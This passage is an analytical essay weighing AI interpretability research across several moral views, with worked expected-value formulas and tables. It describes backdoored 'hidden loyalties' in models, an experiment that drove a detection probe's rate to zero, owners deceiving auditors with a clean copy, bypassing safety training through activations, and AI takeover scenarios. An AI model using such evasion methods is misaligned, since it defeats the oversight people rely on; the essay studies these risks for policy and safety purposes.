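### Whether wider access spreads scrutiny or misuse

Publishing a model's weights gives the most people a chance to inspect it. Supporters argue that no single company or government can then suppress a finding, and that people can correct a bias as well as expose it. For example, the American company Perplexity published an uncensored version of DeepSeek's censored model. Peter argues that doctors, governments and other communities could adapt open models to their own standards at far lower cost than training new ones, and that this would weaken a few companies' control over public information.

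Opponents can point to the same flexibility. Peter acknowledges that online communities have removed the safeguards from open models and obtained instructions for building bombs. Lamerton and Roger used only ordinary training to make an open model encourage political violence. Someone with worse motives could do the same and offer the result as a helpful free chatbot.

Open weights also allow less scrutiny than they seem to. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Henry points out that few outsiders have the computing power to study it. Most people who download a model also cannot see its training data. For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations. This might reveal something about the text, but the smaller model would not share a loyalty someone had planted in the closed one.

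Wider access to inspection tools also helps a person who builds a hidden loyalty into a model, because they can use the tools to check whether it can be detected. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. A dishonest owner always controls the training. Auditors could keep their probes secret and publish only the general method, but then outsiders would have to trust the auditors.

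A model's owner could let many independent groups read the training data and activations on its premises while letting very few people change the weights. More people could then examine the model without receiving copies that anyone could modify. The groups would also need to confirm that the model they inspected is the one in use, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights, because the owner could otherwise show them a clean copy and deploy a different one.

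The benefit of wider access also depends on how dangerous the model is. Publishing a model that can help with serious attacks may lower the odds of human survival, even if it makes hidden loyalties harder to keep secret. Publishing a model too weak to do much harm adds little danger, but a ruler would not rely on such a model to run an army. For the most powerful models, where a hidden loyalty would matter most, the case for allowing many inspectors is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing the weights.

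## What different moral views count as a gain

Two people could agree about all of interpretability's effects and still disagree about whether to support it. If publishing a model's weights would expose hidden loyalties but make a catastrophic attack slightly more likely, one may care more about exposing the loyalties and the other about preventing the attack. Five moral views lead to different conclusions in such cases. The political ideal of freedom from arbitrary power adds an objection that applies even when the outcome is good. Many people find more than one of these persuasive, so they have reason to prefer research that does fairly well on several.

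### Survival first

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for giving priority to avoiding extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. His main reason was the number of people who could live in the future. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), quotes Bostrom's estimate that lowering this risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. One millionth of a percentage point is 1 in 100 million, so the estimate implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives, over a million times today's population:

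10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10⁸ lives = 100 × 1,000,000 lives

For someone who accepts this, interpretability is valuable mainly if it prevents an AI takeover. Getting new medicines a few years earlier matters little compared with such a long future. Even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile in theory if it lowers existential risk, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. On this view, capability spillover is therefore almost entirely harmful.

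Who controls AI still matters on this view, because a permanent dictatorship that destroyed most of humanity's potential would also be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A dictatorship that fell after a century would not be, so a supporter of this view might accept a large but temporary concentration of power in exchange for a small reduction in extinction risk.

The verdict on interpretability would change if the field's capability discoveries came well before its safety discoveries, as Soares feared. It would also change if clean results regularly led developers to release dangerous models they would otherwise have withheld.

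Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's estimate literally. If a tiny reduction in risk outweighs 100 million lives, it could seem to justify almost anything. A security agency might demand the power to secretly rewrite every company's models, and make the uncheckable claim that this lowered the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point.

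Supporters can reply that caring about outcomes doesn't commit them to accepting whatever means would achieve those outcomes. They also don't need to rely on tiny probabilities to defend interpretability. If AI has even a 5% chance of causing extinction, people who care only about their own grandchildren have a strong reason to reduce that chance.

### A better future for the survivors

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, agrees that the long-term future matters enormously but thinks there may be more to gain from improving it than from making survival more likely. He illustrates this with numbers close to his own estimates. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and a surviving future would on average be 10% as good as the best one people could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of that best future. Making every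 surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much. Improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all risk of catastrophe.

MacAskill wants society to reach a state he calls viatopia, in which it can guide itself towards a near-best future. He doesn't claim to know what the best future would look like, and he thinks committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. In viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many possible futures were still open.

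Someone with this view would care most about how interpretability affects control over AI. A method that let one company fix the values of the most powerful AI would be harmful even if those values seemed admirable today, because it would close off alternatives. Interpretability could also help keep alternatives open by letting many groups check models for secret loyalties. MacAskill also wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and not merely to accept correction. Interpretability could help developers tell whether a model has such values or has only learned to sound as if it does.

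He also argues, crediting Philip Trammell, that preventing a catastrophe may be less valuable because a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways. For example, if only interpretability stopped a takeover, companies had probably been reckless and governments had failed to restrain them. The same companies and governments would then shape the future.

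MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is tractability, or how much difference people can make. Preventing extinction has a lasting effect because humanity cannot recover from it. But reformers could spend years improving an AI company's rules, and its next chief executive could discard them. He replies that some work might have lasting effects, such as preventing a small group from seizing power and improving early decisions about who governs space. Work on a larger problem can also be worthwhile even if progress is harder. If the problem he focuses on is 36 times as large as the survival problem, solving 1% of it is worth as much as solving 36% of the survival problem.

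He concludes only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority. If the values people give AI during the next few decades had little lasting influence, his view would support much the same interpretability research as the survival-first view. If those values were likely to last and editing tools mainly helped whoever already owned the models, interpretability could be a loss on his view even if it made a takeover somewhat less likely.

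### Preventing extreme suffering

Other people care most about avoiding the worst futures. *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (Gloor, 2016) describes a family of views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, though most also value other things. Gloor's later essay, *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, discusses the broader group of views that in practice mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. Supporters of these views worry especially about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale.

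Gloor gives an example in which 10% of possible futures stay much like today, with all suffering confined to Earth, and another 10% spread suffering through space on an astronomical scale. Lowering the chance of the second kind of future by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into a paradise. Human extinction would make most s-risks much less likely, so Gloor thinks that, on downside-focused views, reducing extinction risk is unlikely to be a good use of effort. He still thinks AI alignment is probably positive, especially with certain precautions.

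People who share these priorities disagree about whether keeping AI under human control would reduce suffering. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) distinguishes three ways in which AI could lead to it:

- People control the AI, but the result is bad. A cruel government might torture its enemies, or an indifferent public might allow vast numbers of digital minds to suffer, much as people now tolerate factory farming.
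- Developers nearly succeed in giving the AI good values, but a mistake leads to a terrible outcome. The paper calls this a "near miss".
- Nobody controls the AI, and it causes suffering while pursuing its own goals.

Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. He warns that a rogue AI might not care about preventing the suffering of less powerful creatures. But keeping people in control reduces suffering only if those people care enough about preventing it.

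For someone focused on suffering, partly successful value editing is a particular concern. An AI indifferent to people might have little reason to create minds that suffer, but one that wanted to create conscious beings and was slightly wrong about what was good for them might create a great many such minds. Raj found that steering one behaviour can shift others, which is a minor problem in a chatbot but could be disastrous in an AI that was shaping the future. Someone with this concern might therefore want researchers to find ways to detect cruelty, or to make editing errors harmless, before trying to give AI a complete set of human values. They would support value editing much more if there were evidence that imperfect edits tend to be harmless.

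Critics think people who hold such views are too willing to give up an enormous amount of happiness to prevent suffering. Taken to an extreme, the views could make extinction seem good. Gloor replies that the critics seem too willing to accept extreme suffering for some greater good. He also argues that moral uncertainty and cooperation are strong reasons to prevent suffering in ways that people with other values can support. For instance, researchers could remove a model's tendency to make cruel threats without giving up the good the model might do.

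The Center for Reducing Suffering, co-founded by Tobias Baumann, compares merely avoiding extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose possible results include s-risks. It notes that people who disagree about whether to buy more tickets can still agree to make each ticket better. MacAskill would give suffering perhaps 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, but he suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority, partly because reliable ways to reduce s-risks have been so hard to find.

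### People alive now

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count. He compares the decision to a patient's choice about risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

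In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33%. These are break-even points, and most people would probably demand much better odds. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

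People also have the option of waiting while safety research continues. In another of Bostrom's models, which does not discount future years, the best delay is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe from launching now, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If p is 20%, the results are:

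| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

Interpretability could make a longer wait worthwhile even for people who care only about those alive now, because each year of waiting would remove more of the danger. If progress were very rapid, the worthwhile wait would be shorter again, because researchers would soon finish most of the useful work.

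Bostrom expects safety research to be especially productive just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. Interpretability would be most valuable during that pause, provided decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

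Capability spillover can be a benefit on this view, because getting advanced AI sooner might save people who would otherwise die before it arrives. About 5 million people die each month, though even a very capable AI could not save all of them immediately. Old, sick or poor people have the most reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and may not survive a long delay.

The control effect changes the calculation surprisingly little. Suppose the launch produced a dictatorship in which a year of life was a tenth as good as a year today. People would live so much longer that the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to about 71%. Many people would reject that launch, which suggests that even quality-adjusted life expectancy leaves out much of what they value.

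Haggstrom objects more broadly that most people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives, and he himself cares about future generations. He also argues that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom considers people's concern for one another and thinks it may roughly balance out, since young people who could wait also care about older relatives who cannot. This does not address concern for people not yet born. But he also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

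Someone who gives most weight to people alive now would judge interpretability differently if inspections caused long delays without making the eventual launch much safer. They would also judge it differently if superintelligence did little for human health, because capability spillover would then bring much less benefit to weigh against the danger.

### AI systems that may have interests of their own

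AI systems might be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. The previous views mostly treat AI as a danger to people or a tool for helping them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI Welfare Question* reports that Kyle Fish, who researches AI welfare at Anthropic, estimates a 20% chance that current models have some form of conscious experience.

In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) examined what this would mean for safety research. According to MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, they treat interpretability as a form of surveillance and alignment training as a way of altering a being's values. They also discuss confining models, deceiving them and shutting them down. Doing these things to a person would require a very good reason.

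Reading a model's internals could also be a form of care, much as a doctor examines a patient who cannot describe the pain. Models' statements about themselves are weak evidence because models learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Long told Luisa Rodriguez that Claude readily described loneliness between conversations and distress at losing its memories, but that there were reasons to doubt these reports. Anthropic has also observed Claude models switching back and forth between conflicting answers, which it calls "answer thrashing". This might reflect felt conflict or an ordinary malfunction, and researchers would have a better chance of telling which if they understood the computations behind it.

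Editing raises a harder problem. Suppose researchers find a pattern that is active whenever a model says a task distresses it. They suppress the pattern, and the model now says it is happy to do the task. The edit may have relieved real distress or only stopped the model from reporting it, and the model's answers would be the same either way. Even if the distress is gone, some would object to changing a being so that it enjoys serving people. Others would see little difference between this edit and the original training, which also gave the model its preferences without asking it.

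For someone with this view, the most important question about interpretability is therefore whether it can reveal what is good or bad for a model. Good evidence that current models feel nothing would remove most of the moral objection to editing them. If there were good evidence that they can suffer, careless editing would be a serious wrong, repeated across every copy of the model. Interpretability would also become much more valuable, as long as developers used it to find and relieve suffering rather than hide it.

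Critics worry that concern for AI could endanger people. If developers stopped inspecting or correcting models out of respect for them, a dangerous model would be more likely to go undetected. The essay *Understand, align, cooperate* acknowledges real tensions but argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems also protect humans. For example, a developer who understands what a model wants can more easily notice a threat and avoid mistreating the model.

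An AI takeover might be bad for AI systems too. A comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports Carl Shulman's argument that a takeover could be even worse for their welfare than human control. The AI that took over might not care about the others. Long wants to keep humans from permanently treating AI systems somewhat like animals in factory farms, but he told 80,000 Hours that failed alignment could instead produce a hostile AI.

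These replies reduce the conflict but don't remove it. *AI alignment versus AI ethical treatment* (2025) argues that the most obvious solution, not creating AI systems that deserve moral consideration, may be unrealistic. If developers create such systems anyway, they may have to choose between a safety measure that protects many people and the interests of the model they apply it to.

### Freedom from arbitrary power

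Someone who judges AI only by its results might welcome a wise and kind controller. Republicanism, a political tradition unrelated to the American party, gives a reason to object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its modern supporters define political liberty as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power, a doctrine the philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to develop. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. An earlier entry in the encyclopedia describes this freedom as not being "stood over by anyone, even a benevolent and protective despot".

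Suppose the head of an AI company can secretly edit a model that courts, schools and hundreds of millions of people rely on. This person is generous and never makes a harmful change, but the users still depend on that goodwill and would have no protection if the person changed or a worse successor took over. Republican political philosophers would object to the power itself, whether or not anyone had used it. They could make the same objection to a benevolent AI that governed people who could not overrule it.

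On this view, a more precise editing tool makes people less free if its owner answers to nobody. If independent institutions can use a better inspection tool to discover an edit, and have the power to reverse it, that tool makes people freer. Whether a tool counts as a gain therefore depends much more on who has access to it and whether anyone can challenge them than on how the controller has behaved so far.

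Someone who puts survival first could reply that people have to be alive to benefit from freedom. If a secretive laboratory were the only organization able to prevent a takeover, it might be right to let it act. Without giving up their objection, republicans could accept this and support emergency powers that expire on a fixed date and that courts or legislators can review, because these limits would make the laboratory's power less arbitrary.

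A republican can ask for protection against realistic abuses of power without demanding complete protection from arbitrary power, which seems impossible because some group could always conspire to dominate everyone else. A company could provide some of this protection, and still correct faults in its models, if an independent body had to approve any change to the models' values and could check that the company had made only that change.

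## Calculating the net effect with worked numbers

A short formula can combine an advance's effects on survival and on control, making it easier to see which assumptions determine whether the advance is worth having. The numbers in the examples are invented for illustration and are not estimates of interpretability's real effects.

### The formula

Let p be the chance that humanity survives advanced AI, V the average value of the future if it does, and U the average value if it doesn't. A value of 1 means the best future people could feasibly achieve, and 0 means a future with nothing good or bad in it, such as one that follows a painless extinction. Futures with more bad than good have negative values. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which uses a similar scale, defines the best feasible future as one so good that a person thinks there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance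 of anything better.

Without the advance, the expected value of the future is:

pV + (1 − p)U

The advance changes the chance of survival by Δp and the value of surviving futures by ΔV. If U stays the same, the expected value becomes:

(p + Δp)(V + ΔV) + (1 − p − Δp)U

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the net change:

ΔpV + ΔpΔV − ΔpU + pΔV = Δp(V + ΔV − U) + pΔV

The first term, Δp(V + ΔV − U), is the survival effect. It multiplies the extra chance of survival, Δp, by how much better survival is than failure once the advance has changed the value of survival from V to V + ΔV. The second term, pΔV, is the control effect. Humanity would have survived with probability p without the advance, and the advance changes the value of those futures by ΔV.

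Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) divides the total differently. It multiplies Δp by the old value of a surviving future and ΔV by the new chance of survival. When U is 0, both methods give the same total and differ only in which term includes the small product ΔpΔV. Multiplying Δp by the new value and ΔV by the new chance would count that product twice.

### Five cases

Suppose that p is 0.80 and Δp is +0.02, so the advance raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. If V is 0.9, ΔV is −0.01 and U is 0, the net change is 0.02 × 0.89 − 0.80 × 0.01, or +0.0098. That is a gain of about 1% of the value of the best feasible future. Other assumptions give different results:

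| V | ΔV | U | Survival effect | Control effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.0178 | −0.0080 | +0.0098 |
| 0.3 | −0.03 | 0 | +0.0054 | −0.0240 | −0.0186 |
| −0.1 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.0018 | +0.0080 | +0.0062 |
| −0.1 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.0022 | −0.0080 | −0.0102 |
| 0.3 | −0.03 | −0.5 | +0.0154 | −0.0240 | −0.0086 |

When V is 0.3, surviving futures are already mediocre, and the advance makes them a tenth worse, perhaps by helping one company entrench itself. The extra two percentage points of survival add little value, while the loss affects every future in which humanity would have survived anyway.

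When V is −0.1, surviving futures are on average slightly worse than nothing, for example because they contain vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Making survival more likely is then a small loss, so the advance is worthwhile only if it improves those futures enough to outweigh that loss. People disagree about whether V could be negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, conclude that V probably isn't negative, but they accept that the answer is not obvious.

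A U of −0.5 means that failure is much worse than painless extinction, as it might be if a hostile AI caused enormous suffering. With this value, the survival effect nearly triples, and the net loss shrinks by more than half but doesn't disappear.

### The break-even condition

The advance is a net gain when:

ΔV > −Δp(V − U) / (p + Δp)

If U is 0 and V is positive, the advance does more good than harm as long as surviving futures lose less than Δp / (p + Δp) of their value, which here is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. The loss is 1.1% in the first case, so the advance is a net gain, and 10% in the second, so it is a net loss.

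In the second case, the advance would have to raise the chance of survival by about 8.9 percentage points to break even if U is 0, or by 3.1 points if U is −0.5. When V is −0.1 and U is 0, making surviving futures more likely does harm, and the advance must improve those futures by at least 0.0024 to offset it.

Forethought gives an example in which the survival-first view recommends the worse option. Governments can form a strong world government that would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5%. The break-even loss is only 1%, so forming this government would lower expected value by 4% of what the future would be worth if humanity survived without it.

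For small changes, a one-point improvement in V is worth p / (V − U) points of survival probability. Forethought's illustrative figures, an 80% chance of survival and a 10% value for surviving futures, give a ratio of 8. Forethought considers ratios from 1.3 to 99 reasonable. Someone who thinks surviving futures would be nearly ideal should therefore care much more about an advance's effect on survival than someone who thinks they would be far from ideal.

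### Adding up the effects

In practice, Δp and ΔV each combine several effects. One invented set of figures that produces the first case is:

| Effect of the advance | Δp | ΔV |
|---|---|---|
| Developers detect and fix dangerous models | +0.040 | – |
| Capability spillover leaves less time to prepare | −0.008 | – |
| False assurance leads to dangerous releases | −0.005 | – |
| People delegate more to AI | −0.007 | −0.006 |
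| Controllers edit models' values for their own ends | – | −0.010 |
| Outsiders gain access and expose hidden loyalties | – | +0.006 |
| Total | +0.020 | −0.010 |

At the figure used here, detection prevents a fifth of the failures that would otherwise occur. If it prevented only a tenth, Δp would fall to zero and the net change to −0.008. With the other figures unchanged, detection has to add about 0.029 for the advance to break even. The result therefore depends heavily on how many dangerous models the tools catch that other methods would miss. Naseem warns that the resources needed for interpretability may grow faster than models' capabilities, which would make detection less useful when the danger is greatest.

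Delegation appears in both columns because it does two kinds of harm. It causes extra failures that end in extinction or permanent overthrow, which count toward Δp, and a gradual loss of influence among people who survive, which counts toward ΔV.

A few rules prevent double counting:

- An AI takeover counts only in Δp, even if it leaves people alive.
- A permanent human dictatorship counts only in ΔV. Someone who treats it as an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom does, can count it in Δp but must then leave it out of ΔV.
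- Harm from trust that the evidence doesn't support counts as false assurance. Harm from extra delegation that the evidence does support counts as delegation.
- The benefit of detection assumes the original schedule. The spillover figure then covers any benefit lost because powerful models arrive sooner.
- The figure for editing assumes that only owners can inspect their models. The figure for access then covers the improvement when outsiders can inspect them too.

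Editing can also lower the chance of survival. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that someone with access to a model's activations can bypass its safety training with simple arithmetic, without retraining the model. If a terrorist used the resulting model to cause a catastrophe, the loss would count toward Δp.

Capability spillover might also do some good by bringing the benefits of AI forward. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that if humanity lasts a million years, advancing progress by one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. By the same reasoning, a month is worth about one in 12 million, far too little to offset the invented loss of 0.008. Earlier progress may even be harmful if it also brings forward humanity's end, as Ord points out in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*.

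For people who care only about those alive now, a month matters more, but still not much. Even if advanced AI could immediately prevent every death, getting it a month sooner would justify only about 0.06 percentage points of extra risk.

### Kinds of work under different moral views

These totals treat interpretability as a single advance, but funders and researchers choose between particular kinds of work. The signs in the table are judgements about each kind's likely net effect, with a plus for a gain and a minus for a loss. A question mark means the sign depends on one assumption. The other signs are fairly stable.

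| Moral view | Detection open to outsiders | Private detection | Incident forensics | Value editing | Published basic science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival first | +? | +? | + | +? | +? |
| A better future for survivors | + | −? | + | −? | +? |
| Preventing extreme suffering | +? | +? | +? | −? | +? |
| People alive now | +? | +? | + | +? | +? |
| Interests of AI systems | +? | +? | +? | −? | +? |
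| Freedom from arbitrary power | + | −? | +? | −? | +? |

Incident forensics, or using a model's internals to explain something it has already done, has the most dependable benefits. It starts from a known failure, so it doesn't produce a clean result that people might trust too much, and it can give both developers and the public a reason to be more careful. Lindsey lists the need for clear public explanations of why models misbehave as one reason for the new priorities of Anthropic's team. For people concerned with arbitrary power, the benefit depends on whether investigators can publish findings that a model's owner would rather hide.

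Detection tools that outsiders can use are a stable gain for people who want a better future or freedom from arbitrary power, because outsiders can expose hidden loyalties even if the tools do nothing for survival. If V is 0.3, outside access raises it by 0.006, and false assurance lowers the chance of survival by 0.005, the net change is still +0.0033. On the survival-first and present-people views, the sign of the net change depends on whether developers treat clean results as proof of safety.

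Whether private detection is a gain or a loss on those two views also depends on that assumption. For someone who wants a better future, it is a loss if the owner can use it to gain lasting power, and otherwise probably a gain. For someone concerned with arbitrary power, it depends on whether the owner is accountable to anyone.

The same research can support both private and open detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text-writing tool inside Anthropic and also released the code for training such tools, along with trained versions for popular open models.

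The developers of the steering toolkit in *AI Steerability 360* (2026) acknowledge that people can misuse such tools, depending on who controls them, and that it is not yet clear who should decide what to steer a model towards. The deciding assumption about value editing differs from view to view:

- For survival and for people alive now, it is whether edits still work in situations that developers never tested.
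- For a better future, it is whether edited values last and mainly serve whoever owns the models.
- For preventing suffering, it is whether slightly wrong values could lead to terrible outcomes.
- For the interests of AI systems, it is whether models have interests that editing can harm.
- For freedom from arbitrary power, it is whether independent institutions can block or reverse an edit.

On the survival and present-people views, the value of published basic science depends on whether the safety discoveries come before the major capability discoveries. If most neurons are readable, as Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, auditors could use his openly published work, but so could companies trying to build stronger models. The benefits of published basic science for freedom and a better future depend on whether outsiders have enough computing power and access to models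 to use it.

Most of the remaining question marks depend on two other assumptions. People focused on suffering would change most of their pluses to minuses if they thought a future under human control would contain more suffering than the alternative. For people concerned about the welfare of AI systems, most signs depend on whether developers would relieve any distress they found.

### Limits of the model

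The formula assumes that the futures interpretability saves are about as good as other surviving futures. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, challenges this assumption, and Forethought illustrates the problem with two equally likely worlds:

| World | Chance of catastrophe | Value of the future if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run | 38% | 1% |

The average value across the two worlds is 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future they save is only 1.9%.

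The same problem could make the net change in the first case negative. It falls from +0.0098 to −0.0002 if the futures that interpretability saves are worth 0.4 on average instead of 0.9. The correlation could also have the opposite sign. If computing power yields much more intelligence than people expect, takeover becomes more likely, but the best futures may also be better. Forethought finds this argument weaker but considers the matter debatable.

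Funders also need to know what would happen without them. If there is a 75% chance that a company would have developed the same tools in time, the funder can claim only a quarter of both effects, and the net gain in the first case falls to about +0.0025. If the company would probably have developed the detection tools but not the editing tools, Δp falls to 0.005 while ΔV stays at −0.01, which gives a loss of about 0.0036. Ord makes a similar point about lasting improvements, many of which would have happened later anyway. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that Google DeepMind's team chooses problems where it has a comparative advantage. Other funders may therefore achieve more by supporting work that large companies are unlikely to do.

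A positive result doesn't show that interpretability is the best use of the money, because Forethought only compares an action with wasting the same time or money. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists opportunity cost among the risks of interpretability, along with false confidence, failures in deployment and malicious use. Interpretability researchers might achieve more by working on security or behavioural tests.

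Interpretability could also change how bad failure is. If it changes U by ΔU, the net change gains another term:

(1 − p − Δp)ΔU

If imperfect value editing makes some AI takeovers much crueller, lowering U by 0.1, the net effect in the first case falls by 0.018, from a gain of 0.0098 to a loss of 0.0082. This possibility matters especially to people who worry about near misses.

The formula also requires a single scale for everything that matters. Ord notes that such a framework leaves out parts of morality that don't concern value, such as personal freedoms or rules that nobody may break. Someone who thinks it is wrong to give one company unchecked power over billions of people might reject a project with a positive total, just as most people would not frame an innocent person to prevent a riot. They could still use the formula to compare the projects they consider permissible.

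Adding results across moral views is harder still, because a gain of 0.01 on one view may not be the same size as a gain of 0.01 on another. Forethought describes several ways to convert between them, such as assuming that all views agree on the size of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, or on how bad it is to stub a toe. These methods can give very different answers, and philosophers have not agreed on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons make sense. It is safer to calculate the result separately for each view and look for projects that are positive on most of them.
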